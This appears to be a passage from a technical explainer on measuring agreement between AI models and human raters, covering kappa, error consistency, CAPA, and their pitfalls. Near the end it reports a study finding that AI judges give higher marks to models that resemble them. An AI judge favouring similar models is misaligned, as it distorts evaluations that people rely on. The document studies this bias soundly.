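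A majority vote over several runs would help GPT-5.4-mini but would do little for a judge whose verdicts change with the wording. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy was the most damaging edit for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, changing 6.4% and 9.1% of their verdicts, respectively, beyond the rerun rate. For GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the study, edits overall changed no more verdicts than reruns did.

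An AI judge may label the same item differently when it is rerun, and this inconsistency also lowers its agreement with people. A single kappa against human labels can't show whether a judge misinterprets the task or labels close cases inconsistently, but repeated runs can.

### Six safety judges that disagree

Reporting several statistics together can reveal causes that any one of them would hide, as in the six-judge, six-language safety study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and was also one of the judges, so it may have favored its own work.

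The judges agreed fairly well on the safety of 56 English answers to requests about subjects such as violence and crime, with raw agreement of 92% and an alpha of 0.60. Raw agreement was 74% and alpha was −0.04 on the other 300 answers, which gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, for example by predicting a credit score.

| Judge | Average raw agreement with the other five | Average kappa |
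|---|---|---|
| Command-A | 84.7% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.7% | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.9% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.6% | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.6% | 0.02 |

Claude Haiku called most of these answers unsafe, and the others called most of them safe. The averages imply that the other five judges agreed with each other 93% of the time, but with an average kappa of only 0.07. Alpha is therefore low both because Haiku applied a different standard and because the other five used "unsafe" so rarely, and on such different answers, that their agreement was hardly better than chance. Both kappa and raw agreement are needed to see this, because all six judges look similar on kappa alone, and raw agreement alone makes Haiku look like the only problem.

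Haiku also differs from Gemma and GPT-4o-mini in how consistently it judges the same answers across languages. Its safety verdicts matched 80% of the time, with an alpha of 0.58. Gemma's matched 98.8% of the time, with an alpha of 0.29. GPT-4o-mini's always matched, but its alpha is undefined because it gave every answer the same label.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw and chance-corrected agreement together, and their data support this. But the study has no human reference labels, so neither measure can establish which judge was right. A majority vote would have overruled Haiku on most of the answers. Yet the instructions given to all six judges included, as an example of unsafe content, advice in regulated fields where bad guidance could have negative consequences. Haiku gave essentially this reason for its verdicts, so it may have followed the instructions most closely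 even though it agreed least with the other judges.

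## How accuracy inflates agreement

Suppose two models answer four-option questions, with the options shuffled so that the correct answer falls equally often on each letter. Each model gets 90% of the questions right. Their errors are independent, and each model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. Both are wrong on another 1%, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those, so they give the same answer 81.3% of the time. Each model uses each letter for a quarter of its answers, so chance agreement is 25%. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.813 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.75, or "substantial" agreement, even though the models agree almost entirely because both are usually right.

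If both models are right only half the time and their errors are just as independent, they give the same answer to 33.3% of the questions and kappa is 0.11. For two such models with the same accuracy $a$, the formula simplifies to

$$\kappa = \left(\frac{4a-1}{3}\right)^2$$

| Accuracy of both models | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25.0% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.11 |
| 75% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
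| 90% | 81.3% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 0.97 |

In this table, kappa climbs towards 1 only because the models become more accurate. A researcher who calculated kappa for each new generation of models might wrongly conclude that they were becoming more alike.

### The answer key as a common cause

Kappa's baseline assumes that raters choose letters without regard to the question, but a model that knows the answer chooses according to the question. The two models' answers are independent on any single question, but they are correlated across the whole exam because both tend to match the answer key. This correlation doesn't show up in the letter marginals, because shuffling the options keeps them at 25% whatever the accuracy.

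The two safety judges with 90% sensitivity and specificity also made independent errors, and the two-label version of the formula gives their kappa on a balanced sample, $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. Their agreement was informative because there was no answer key. On an exam, the key already shows how well each model does, but not whether the models fail on the same questions.

### Error consistency

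Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this, which they call error consistency. It replaces each answer with "right" or "wrong" and applies Cohen's kappa to those two labels. Observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the share of questions that both raters get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, chance agreement is

$$c_{exp} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

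and error consistency is $(c_{obs} - c_{exp})/(1 - c_{exp})$. For the two models with 90% accuracy, $c_{exp}$ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Independent errors give a $c_{obs}$ of 0.82 as well, so error consistency is zero, as it is in every row of the table above.

The correction for chance is large when raters are accurate. Athreya and Malladi (2026) point out in *More Accurate, Less Human* that two independent raters with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of items. The two judges that called 95% of answers safe without reading them have the same raw agreement, because the arithmetic is identical with "right" in place of "safe".

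The choice between Cohen's and Scott's baselines matters more here than it did for human coders. Scott's pi would pool the two models' accuracies, and Goel and colleagues argue against this with an example in which one model is 20% accurate and the other 80%. They suppose that the two match on half the questions, but models with those accuracies can match on at most 40%. At that maximum, the stronger model gets right every question that the weaker one does. Kappa is then 0.12, while pi is −0.20, because pi counts the gap in accuracy as disagreement.

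Error consistency is flawed because it counts two models as agreeing even when they give different wrong answers. If two models fail on the same half of an exam but never choose the same wrong option, their error consistency is a perfect 1, yet they give the same answer to only half the questions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports it alongside misclassification agreement, which measures how often two raters gave the same wrong answer on the items both got wrong. A single coefficient can also account for different wrong answers, as the next section explains.

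### Image classifiers and people

Geirhos and colleagues developed the measure to test whether image classifiers recognize objects the way people do. Equal accuracy doesn't show that they do, because two systems can reach the same score by different methods. Systems that use the same method should at least tend to misclassify the same images.

Ten people had sorted images into 16 categories after seeing each one for a fifth of a second. The researchers gave the same images to 16 standard neural networks trained on ordinary photographs. The images came in three sets: 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes, and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In that third set, the shape counted as the right answer.

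The networks made very similar errors to each other, even when their designs differed, but their consistency with people was close to zero on the line drawings and the cue-conflict images. On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a consistency of 0.068 with people, compared with 0.331 between people. CORnet-S, a network built to imitate the primate visual system, was no more consistent with people (0.066), but its consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks were very likely using different strategies.

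That conclusion is probably right, but these scores add little to the case for it. People chose the shape for about 78% of the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 for 18%. With accuracies so far apart, the two are bound to differ on most images. As the paper itself shows, $c_{obs}$ cannot exceed $1 - |a_1 - a_2|$. If $a_1$ is the higher accuracy, the highest possible error consistency is

$$\kappa_{max} = \frac{2a_2(1-a_1)}{a_1 + a_2 - 2a_1a_2}$$

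The following table applies this to the published accuracies of ResNet-50 and the average person.

| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

On the line drawings, a score close to zero was almost the only possible result. On the cue-conflict images, 0.068 is more than half of the maximum. The networks all had accuracies between 12% and 27% on the cue-conflict images, so their scores with each other could go much higher. Accuracy alone is enough to show that a network that picks the shape 18% of the time doesn't see these images as people do.

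The silhouettes are a fairer test because the accuracies are closer. On them, networks that classified photographs better also made more human-like errors, and Geirhos and colleagues say the difference between people and machines was narrowing.

Results differ somewhat with a measure that depends less on accuracy. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) suggest in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that error consistency may be "overcalibrated" on accuracy. They use a network's internal activity to estimate how strongly it favours one category over another for each image, do the same with recordings from monkeys' brains, and correlate the results. The average correlation was 0.29 between 43 networks and the monkeys, and 0.57 between the two monkeys. Networks resembled each other about as much as the monkeys did. Accuracy gaps therefore don't seem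 to fully explain why networks differ from primates, but they might explain why networks look unusually similar to each other under error consistency. The comparison is indirect, since it uses monkeys' neurons instead of people's answers.

### What the correction leaves behind

Geirhos and colleagues wrote in their appendix that "Kappa corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) work out the practical consequences in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

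If both raters are perfect, $c_{obs}$ and $c_{exp}$ are both 1 and the score is undefined. If exactly one is perfect, the score is zero whatever the other's accuracy, $a_1$. The perfect rater matches the other on exactly the questions the other gets right, so $c_{obs}$ is $a_1$, and $c_{exp}$ is also $a_1 \times 1 + (1-a_1) \times 0 = a_1$. Because one rater has made no errors to compare, this zero does not suggest independent errors the way a zero usually does.

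Between these extremes, the gap in accuracy sets the limit. For a model with 90% accuracy, the highest possible scores are as follows.

| Accuracy of the other model | Highest possible error consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

Two models with equal accuracy can score as high as 1, but they can score −1 only if both accuracies are 50%. Two models with 90% accuracy must both be right on at least 80% of the questions, so their score can't fall below −0.11. Klein and colleagues say that equal accuracies allow every value from −1 to 1, which is true only of the upper limit.

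These limits complicate the claim that a model becomes less human as it becomes more accurate. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including commercial ones from 2026, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified. On average, the people were right 72% of the time and had a consistency of 0.489 with each other. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four matched that consistency, and the best of them was Claude Opus 4.6.

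Athreya and Malladi argue that arithmetic doesn't explain this, because error consistency is a rescaled covariance:

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, p)}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the model is right on an image and 0 if it is wrong, and $p$ is the share of people who are right on it. The identity is correct, but they are wrong to say that accuracy fixes only the mean of $m$ and leaves the covariance free. Because $m$ is always 0 or 1, its variance at accuracy $a$ is $a(1-a)$, which falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to about 0.01 at 99%, and the covariance has to shrink with it.

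Because people recognized 72% of the silhouettes, a model that recognized 95% could score at most 0.24. Any model at 89% or above could not have reached 0.489, even if it had failed only on images that everyone else found hard. This limit could therefore explain at least some of the shortfall among the most accurate models. Comparing each model's score with the highest score possible at its accuracy would be more informative. Still, the four models that matched people show that being somewhat more accurate than people doesn't rule out human-like errors.

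Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated such a limit for the whole model-vs-human benchmark, which compares classifiers with people on distorted images. For each possible number of correct answers, they worked out which images a model should get right to be as consistent with people as possible. The best achievable score was 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. At higher accuracies, the maximum falls steadily, reaching zero at 100%.

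They also found that blurring the images raised one network's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. Matching people's accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier, scored only 0.31 with an accuracy of 71%.

### Errors as the rare label

When both models are accurate, "wrong" becomes a rare label, and the base-rate problem that affects judges of rare harms returns. If the two models have the same accuracy, and each repeats a share $s$ of the other's errors, the relation between kappa and agreement on a single label gives

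$$\kappa = \frac{s - (1-a)}{a}$$

If two models are both 90% accurate, an error consistency of 0.5 means that each makes 55% of the other's errors. At 99% accuracy, the share is 50.5%. For very accurate models, the score is almost the same as the share of errors in common, so it is easy to interpret, but it is based on very few errors. On 200 questions, two models with 99% accuracy make two errors each. They can have zero, one or two errors in common, so the only possible scores are −0.01, 0.49 and 1.

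### Kappa as a share of copied answers

Klein and colleagues offer another way to read kappa, as the probability that one rater copies the other. Suppose the second rater copies the first rater's answer to each question with probability $p_{copy}$ and otherwise answers independently. If the two have the same marginals, kappa equals $p_{copy}$.

For example, suppose both raters are 75% accurate and the second copies half of the first's results. They always match on the copied half, and they match on the other half at the chance rate, which is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Total agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.8125, so kappa is (0.8125 − 0.625)/0.375 = 0.5, the same as the share copied. This result holds for kappa on any set of labels, including those used for error consistency. Copying is only a way to describe the agreement table, and two models that learned the same misconception from the same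 text would produce the same pattern without any contact.

If the accuracies differ, kappa is $p_{copy}$ multiplied by a mismatch factor. For right and wrong answers, with $a_1$ as the accuracy of the rater whose results the other copies, the factor is

$$f = \frac{2a_1(1-a_1)}{a_1 + a_2 - 2a_1a_2}$$

The interpretation therefore depends on who is assumed to have copied whom. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and their error consistency is 0.30. From the same data, the copied share is 24% if the model copies the person ($f$ = 1.25) and 50% if the person copies the model ($f$ = 0.6).

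The factor is 1 when the rater being copied is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore strongly recommend choosing tasks on which people are right on half the items, so that models of different accuracy can be compared by their copied shares. This solves the problem of interpretation, but a model's accuracy still limits how much it can have copied. A model that is right on 90% of the items can have copied at most 20% of the results of someone who is right on 50%, because half of what it copies is wrong.

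### How many questions are enough?

Studies often report error consistency without any measure of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping to calculate a 95% confidence interval. They resample the questions with replacement, recalculate the score each time, and take the range of the middle 95% of scores.

In their simulations, with a true error consistency of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 questions, and wider for very accurate or very inaccurate raters. With few questions and accuracy near 100%, the scores were also too low on average, because some samples contained no errors from one of the raters and so scored zero. If a model makes a single error on 100 questions, about 37% of the resamples will not include it.

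Their advice is to use at least 1,000 questions and aim for an accuracy of around 75%, and not above 90%. A standard large-sample formula shows why accuracy matters so much. For two raters with the same accuracy $a$, a true error consistency of 0.5 and $N$ questions, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{16\,N\,a(1-a)}}$$

Solving for $N$ gives the number of questions needed for a 95% interval that is 0.2 wide.

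| Accuracy of both raters | Questions needed | Errors per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 384 | 96 |
| 90% | 800 | 80 |
| 95% | 1,516 | 76 |
| 99% | 7,276 | 73 |

The number of questions needed rises nearly twentyfold, while the number of errors hardly changes. The sample needs to include roughly 75 to 100 errors from each rater, so the recommended 1,000 questions are more than enough at 75% accuracy but far too few at 99%.

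Klein and colleagues then recalculated published results for 52 image classifiers on the model-vs-human benchmark. They confirmed its main finding, that people were clearly more consistent with each other than any model was with them. The ranking of the models was less certain, because each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, any of the top ten models could have been second best in consistency with people. That estimate is rougher, because Brain-Score doesn't store the models' individual answers and Klein and colleagues had to simulate them with the copying model.

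Overlapping intervals make the ranking look a little less reliable than it is, because all the models classified the same images and an unusually hard sample affects them together. As Athreya and Malladi note about their own data, an interval for the difference between two models would be narrower than the separate intervals suggest. The resampled rankings of the 52 models also had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 with the original, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. (Klein and colleagues give this share as 88%, but that is tau itself, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch.) The benchmark can distinguish good models from poor ones, but usually can't distinguish a model from the one ranked just below it.

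### Benchmarks that leading models have nearly solved

Benchmarks on which the leading models score 95% or more are poorly suited to comparing those models' errors. Suppose two models score 99% and 97% on an exam of 500 questions. Cohen's kappa on their answers would be above 0.9 even if their errors were independent. Error consistency corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, but the two-point gap in accuracy limits it to 0.49. The better model makes only five errors, and each one that the other model also makes adds about 0.1 to error consistency.

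The few errors that remain may also be of a different kind. If the answer key is wrong on ten questions out of 1,000, two models that answer those questions correctly will both be marked wrong on them. If each model also makes ten errors of its own, on different questions from the other's, both score 98%, half of each model's recorded errors are shared, and error consistency is 0.49, even though all the shared errors come from the key. Wolff and colleagues describe something similar in people. With more time to look at the images, people would make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of the remaining ones would come from lapses of attention and slips of the hand.

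On a nearly solved benchmark, an agreement score, whether low or high, is weak evidence about whether two models have the same weaknesses. Adding more questions of the same kind helps only slowly. Harder questions produce errors much faster, and Xu and colleagues argue for this reason that comparisons on easy tasks are insufficient.

Researchers must not choose the harder questions by looking at the results of the models they are comparing. Suppose two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors answer 1,000 questions, and a researcher discards the 810 that both got right. Of the remaining 190, each model misses 90 that the other gets right, and both miss 10. Each model's accuracy is now 47%, which looks ideal, but they match on only 10 questions. Error consistency is −0.90, so the selection has made independent models look like near-perfect opposites. Choosing questions by how people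 or other models performed on them avoids this problem.

How human-like a model appears may also depend on how hard the test is. Xu and colleagues grouped distorted images by how much the distortion reduced people's accuracy, and compared models with people within each group. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like. The two main types of image-only network switched order between moderate and severe distortion, though the paper's abstract and introduction differ on which type was more human-like at which level. On the most distorted images, people were guessing, and their errors no longer matched even other people's.

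## Agreement computed from probabilities

Kappa and error consistency both use a single answer per question, but a language model gives a probability to every option. Its top-1 answer is the option with the highest probability. Suppose two models give the two options of a question probabilities of [0.49, 0.51] and [0.51, 0.49]. These probabilities are almost identical, but the top-1 answers differ, so kappa counts a full disagreement. If the probabilities are instead [0.99, 0.01] and [0.51, 0.49], one model is nearly certain and the other is almost evenly split, but both pick the first option, so kappa counts full agreement.

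Goel and colleagues use these two pairs to argue for a coefficient they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which uses the full probabilities. CAPA also corrects for accuracy and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

A related problem arises in medicine, where a doctor or a model often lists several possible diagnoses. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) objects that kappa uses only the first-ranked diagnosis and treats two closely related conditions as a complete mismatch. In its data, DeepSeek-V3's kappas with individual experts covered the same range as the experts' kappas with each other. The paper attributes this to kappa's lack of resolution, but it could equally mean that the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed among themselves. Comparing longer lists of diagnoses does not easily solve this, because longer lists are more likely to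 overlap.

### The CAPA formula

To calculate observed agreement, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products for each question, and average over all $N$ questions:

$$c^p_{obs} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$$

For one question, the sum is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

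Chance agreement requires an answer key. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The baseline model describes two independent models that give the correct option these probabilities on every question and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With $K$ options per question,

$$c^p_{exp} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}$$

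If the number of options $K$ varies between questions, the average of $1/(K-1)$ over the questions replaces the fraction. CAPA is then $(c^p_{obs} - c^p_{exp})/(1 - c^p_{exp})$. It assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect options instead of using kappa's marginals, which are meaningless on an exam with shuffled options.

When only the chosen answers are available, researchers can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. With two options, this discrete version of CAPA is identical to error consistency. With more than two, it is lower when the models choose different wrong options. If two models fail on the same half of a four-option exam but never choose the same wrong option, observed agreement is 0.50 and chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 0.33. Error consistency is then 1, but discrete CAPA is 0.25. It is above zero because the models fail on the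 same questions, and it would be 1 if they also chose the same wrong options.

Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA keeps the two models' accuracies separate. Goel and colleagues defend this choice with an example in which the models match on half the questions. A pair with accuracies of 20% and 80% then scores 0.26, while a pair with equal accuracies of 50% scores 0. They mistakenly conclude that the equal pair comes out as more similar, although its score is lower.

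### Other versions

For more than two models, Goel and colleagues average observed agreement and chance agreement over all pairs, then apply the formula once. For tasks with real categories, such as sorting photographs by species, they set $K$ to the number of categories. They mention that researchers could then replace the even spread with each model's actual rate of using each wrong category.

The version for exact-match answers, where a model writes its answer without seeing any options, uses only the answers given. It calculates chance agreement as the product of the two models' accuracies, assuming that independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer. Any shared wrong answer therefore counts fully as agreement beyond chance, even if it comes from an obvious slip, such as forgetting to convert minutes to hours.

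*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the choice of coefficient can matter on a small set. Two raters sort six items into three categories. Both are right on the first five, and on the last they choose different wrong categories. Cohen's kappa is 0.71 and error consistency is 1. Mishra and colleagues calculate a CAPA of 0.45 with the exact-match baseline, but the version for fixed categories gives 0.43.

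CAPA doesn't apply when the labels are real categories and there is no answer key, as when AI judges label answers safe or unsafe. For these cases, Goel and colleagues define probabilistic versions of kappa and pi. Both use CAPA's observed agreement. For chance agreement, probabilistic kappa replaces each marginal with the model's average probability for that label, and probabilistic pi first averages these probabilities over the two models. Two judges that are uncertain about the same answers would get some credit for that shared uncertainty. But the correction for marginals works as before, so a rare label would still lower the coefficient.

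### A worked example

Goel and colleagues compare the coefficients on two questions with two options each. The correct answer is the first option on question 1 and the second on question 2.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average probability on the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | [0.9, 0.1] | [0.8, 0.2] | (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 |
| Model 2 | [0.7, 0.3] | [0.6, 0.4] | (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 |

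The overlap is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on question 1 and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on question 2, so observed agreement is 0.61. Chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is 0.105/0.495 = 0.21.

| Coefficient | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CAPA | 0.61 | 0.505 | 0.21 |
| Probabilistic kappa | 0.61 | 0.605 | 0.01 |
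| Probabilistic pi | 0.61 | 0.625 | −0.04 |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |

Both models choose the first option twice, so they are right together once and wrong together once, and their error consistency is perfect. Goel and colleagues report kappa and pi as 0.00, but both are strictly undefined, because observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formulas give zero divided by zero.

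They conclude that only CAPA describes this pair accurately. That is hard to accept, because by CAPA model 2 is more similar to model 1 than to an exact copy of itself. Model 2 has a CAPA of 0.21 with model 1, which is more confident, and only 0.09 with the copy.

### Overlap and similarity

The next table tests CAPA on the two pairs that motivated it and on two pairs of exact copies. It also includes a measure that compares the probabilities directly.

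| Outputs of the two models | Same top-1 answer? | Overlap | Jensen-Shannon divergence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.49, 0.51] and [0.51, 0.49] | no | 0.4998 | 0.0003 |
| [0.99, 0.01] and [0.51, 0.49] | yes | 0.5098 | 0.27 |
| [0.50, 0.50] and [0.50, 0.50] | tied | 0.5000 | 0 |
| [0.99, 0.01] and [0.99, 0.01] | yes | 0.9802 | 0 |

CAPA's observed agreement is nearly the same for the top two rows, and slightly higher for the pair with very different levels of confidence. CAPA therefore removes kappa's exaggerated contrast between these pairs, but it doesn't show that the models in one of them are nearly identical. The product of the probabilities measures how likely two sampled answers are to match, rather than how closely the two sets of probabilities match.

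The Jensen-Shannon divergence addresses the question of matching. It measures how far each model's probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, are from their average, $M$:

$$JSD = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical and 1 when the models put all their probability on different options. Some researchers use its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. The divergence does not correct for accuracy. If two models are always fully confident, it is 0 on every question where they agree and 1 on every other question, so one minus its average is raw agreement, which rises with accuracy. Goel and colleagues considered putting the divergence into the kappa formula but decided against it because the result would be hard to interpret. They leave open the problem of finding an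 accuracy-corrected version that keeps the divergence's mathematical properties.

A little algebra shows what CAPA rewards instead. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that two models give to the correct option on a question. With two options per question,

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q_1, q_2)}{1-c^p_{exp}}$$

The score is positive if the models tend to give the correct answer more probability on the same questions. Two copies of a model that always outputs [0.5, 0.5] score 0, since $q$ never varies. For two copies of any model, the score is $\mathrm{Var}(q)/[\bar q(1-\bar q)]$, where $\bar q$ is the average of $q$. This equals 1 only if the model always puts all its probability on one option.

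Suppose a model answers 80% of two-option questions correctly and is equally confident in every answer. Its agreement score with an exact copy of itself depends heavily on that confidence.

| Probability the model gives its chosen answer | Average probability on the correct option | CAPA with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.26 |
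| 60% | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Whether this is a defect depends on how people run the models. If two systems draw their answers at random from [0.5, 0.5], their errors are independent, so a CAPA of zero is correct, and a person who uses one to check the other gets the full benefit of a second opinion. If the same systems always return the top-1 answer, the copies in the table fail on the same questions, and the discrete version's score of 1 is the relevant one. In either case, a low CAPA does not establish that two models work differently.

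CAPA can also detect differences that don't show in the top-1 answers. Mishra and colleagues construct two models that each put 0.50 on the correct one of three options. On every question, one model puts 0.45 on one wrong option and 0.05 on the other, and the second model does the reverse. Cohen's kappa is 1 because the top-1 answers are always the same. CAPA is −0.128 because the models would usually make different mistakes if they sampled their answers. Even with an exact copy of itself, either model would score only +0.128, so for models this unsure, reversing the second choice lowers CAPA by about a quarter of a point.

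### The range of the scale

CAPA lies between −1 and 1, but it can approach −1 only when chance agreement is one half. Suppose that two fully confident models give opposite answers to every two-option question, and that one is right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Observed agreement is 0 and chance agreement is 0.18, so CAPA is (0 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = −0.22. Goel and colleagues don't consider this a problem for exams, where models are generally meant to give the same correct answer. For other uses, such as preference judgments, Goel and colleagues recommend rescaling negative scores so that the lowest possible agreement gives −1.

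Positive scores are also hard to compare across levels of accuracy. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) instead describe shared errors by the correlation between two models' hidden scores. They assume that each model has a hidden score for every item and errs when the score crosses that model's threshold. A more accurate model's scores cross its threshold less often. The correlation then measures how strongly the two models' errors go together, separately from how often they err.

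On two-option questions with one answer per model, a hidden correlation of 0.5 gives a CAPA of 0.33 if both models are right half the time, 0.25 if both are right 90% of the time and 0.12 if both are right 99% of the time. CAPA can therefore fall between two generations of models even if their tendency to fail together has not weakened. However, the hidden correlation is impossible to estimate reliably for a model that gives nearly every item the same label. Among the pairs for which they could estimate it, Li and Hai found an average of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families.

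### Confidence affects the score

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average probability on the correct option approaches accuracy only if the model is also nearly certain. Goel and colleagues omit this second condition. The model in the 80% row of the table above is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the correct option an average probability of 0.68. The average can also exceed accuracy, although Goel and colleagues state that it can't. In their own worked example, it is 0.55 for models that are right half the time.

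CAPA corrects for the probability that a model puts on correct answers, which may be very different from its leaderboard accuracy. If training makes a model more confident without changing its answers, both the correction and the overlap change. The net effect on CAPA can be large, as it is for the copies.

This matters for comparisons between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. Goel and colleagues found that base models' probabilities were calibrated on their benchmarks, while instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one comparison, they calculated CAPA between 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families. Pairs of base models scored between 0.01 and 0.06, and pairs of instruction-tuned models between 0.06 and 0.17. They suggest that similar tuning data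 could explain why instruction-tuned models are more alike. Greater confidence alone would also raise the scores, so the comparison is worth repeating with the discrete version, which ignores confidence.

### Getting the probabilities

Goel and colleagues took each model's log-likelihood for every option from the public records of a leaderboard for open-weight models, then converted these to probabilities that add up to 1 across the options. Companies that offer models only through an interface often don't provide log-likelihoods. Even when they do, the probabilities are less informative for a model that reasons before it answers, because its reasoning has usually determined the answer before it writes the final letter.

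Repeated sampling avoids both problems. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer each question five times and counted matches over all 25 pairings of two models' answers. The average share of matches estimates the same quantity as CAPA's product of probabilities. The resulting scores ranked pairs of models much as CAPA did with one typical answer per question, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.99 across eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Using single answers therefore seems to lose fairly little when ranking pairs of models.

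CAPA's baseline assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, but exam writers include some wrong options because they are tempting. Tieman and Markou found that the wrong answers of two different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread would imply. For two models that each get half of a ten-option exam right, and whose errors are otherwise independent, coincidence at 3.2 times the even-spread rate raises discrete CAPA from zero to 0.08. With accuracies of 30%, it raises discrete CAPA to 0.14. These values are as high as many of the scores between the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, so a small positive CAPA may mean only that both models chose the same tempting wrong options.

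Tieman and Markou describe CAPA as undefined for benchmarks with numeric answers. That is true of the multiple-choice formula, which requires the number of answer options as an input, but the exact-match version would cover numeric answers. Neither version can handle an essay or a long explanation, because the probability of one wording is a poor guide to the probability of its meaning. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they had to limit their similarity scores to multiple-choice questions, even though people mostly use language models to write free text.

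### Do AI judges favour similar models?

Goel and colleagues developed CAPA partly to find out whether AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They started from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with questions from 14 fields, and kept the 8,707 questions that a model could answer without seeing the options. Up to 39 models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to compute each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge.

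Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. The main text reports an average correlation of 0.84 between CAPA and the share of answers that a judge marked correct, while the appendix gives 0.90 with CAPA and 0.85 with error consistency. Much of this correlation can be explained without bias, because the judges are capable models, and other capable models both resemble them more and deserve higher marks.

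After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. All nine were statistically significant, although the lowest, for Llama 3.3 70B, had a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.60. Smaller judges generally had higher correlations than larger ones. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51%, against 41% for Qwen2.5 7B).

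The control for accuracy is weaker than it looks because it uses multiple-choice accuracy, while the judges marked free-text answers. The appendix reports that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well in free text compared with their multiple-choice results, so even a flawless judge would appear to favour them after this control. Five of the nine judges belong to the same two families, so their apparent preference for similar models could partly come from correctly marking better answers. To check their results, the researchers also had a panel of five models mark the same free-text answers with the reference answers in view. The panel's marks would have been a more suitable control, but the researchers didn't use them in the regressions.

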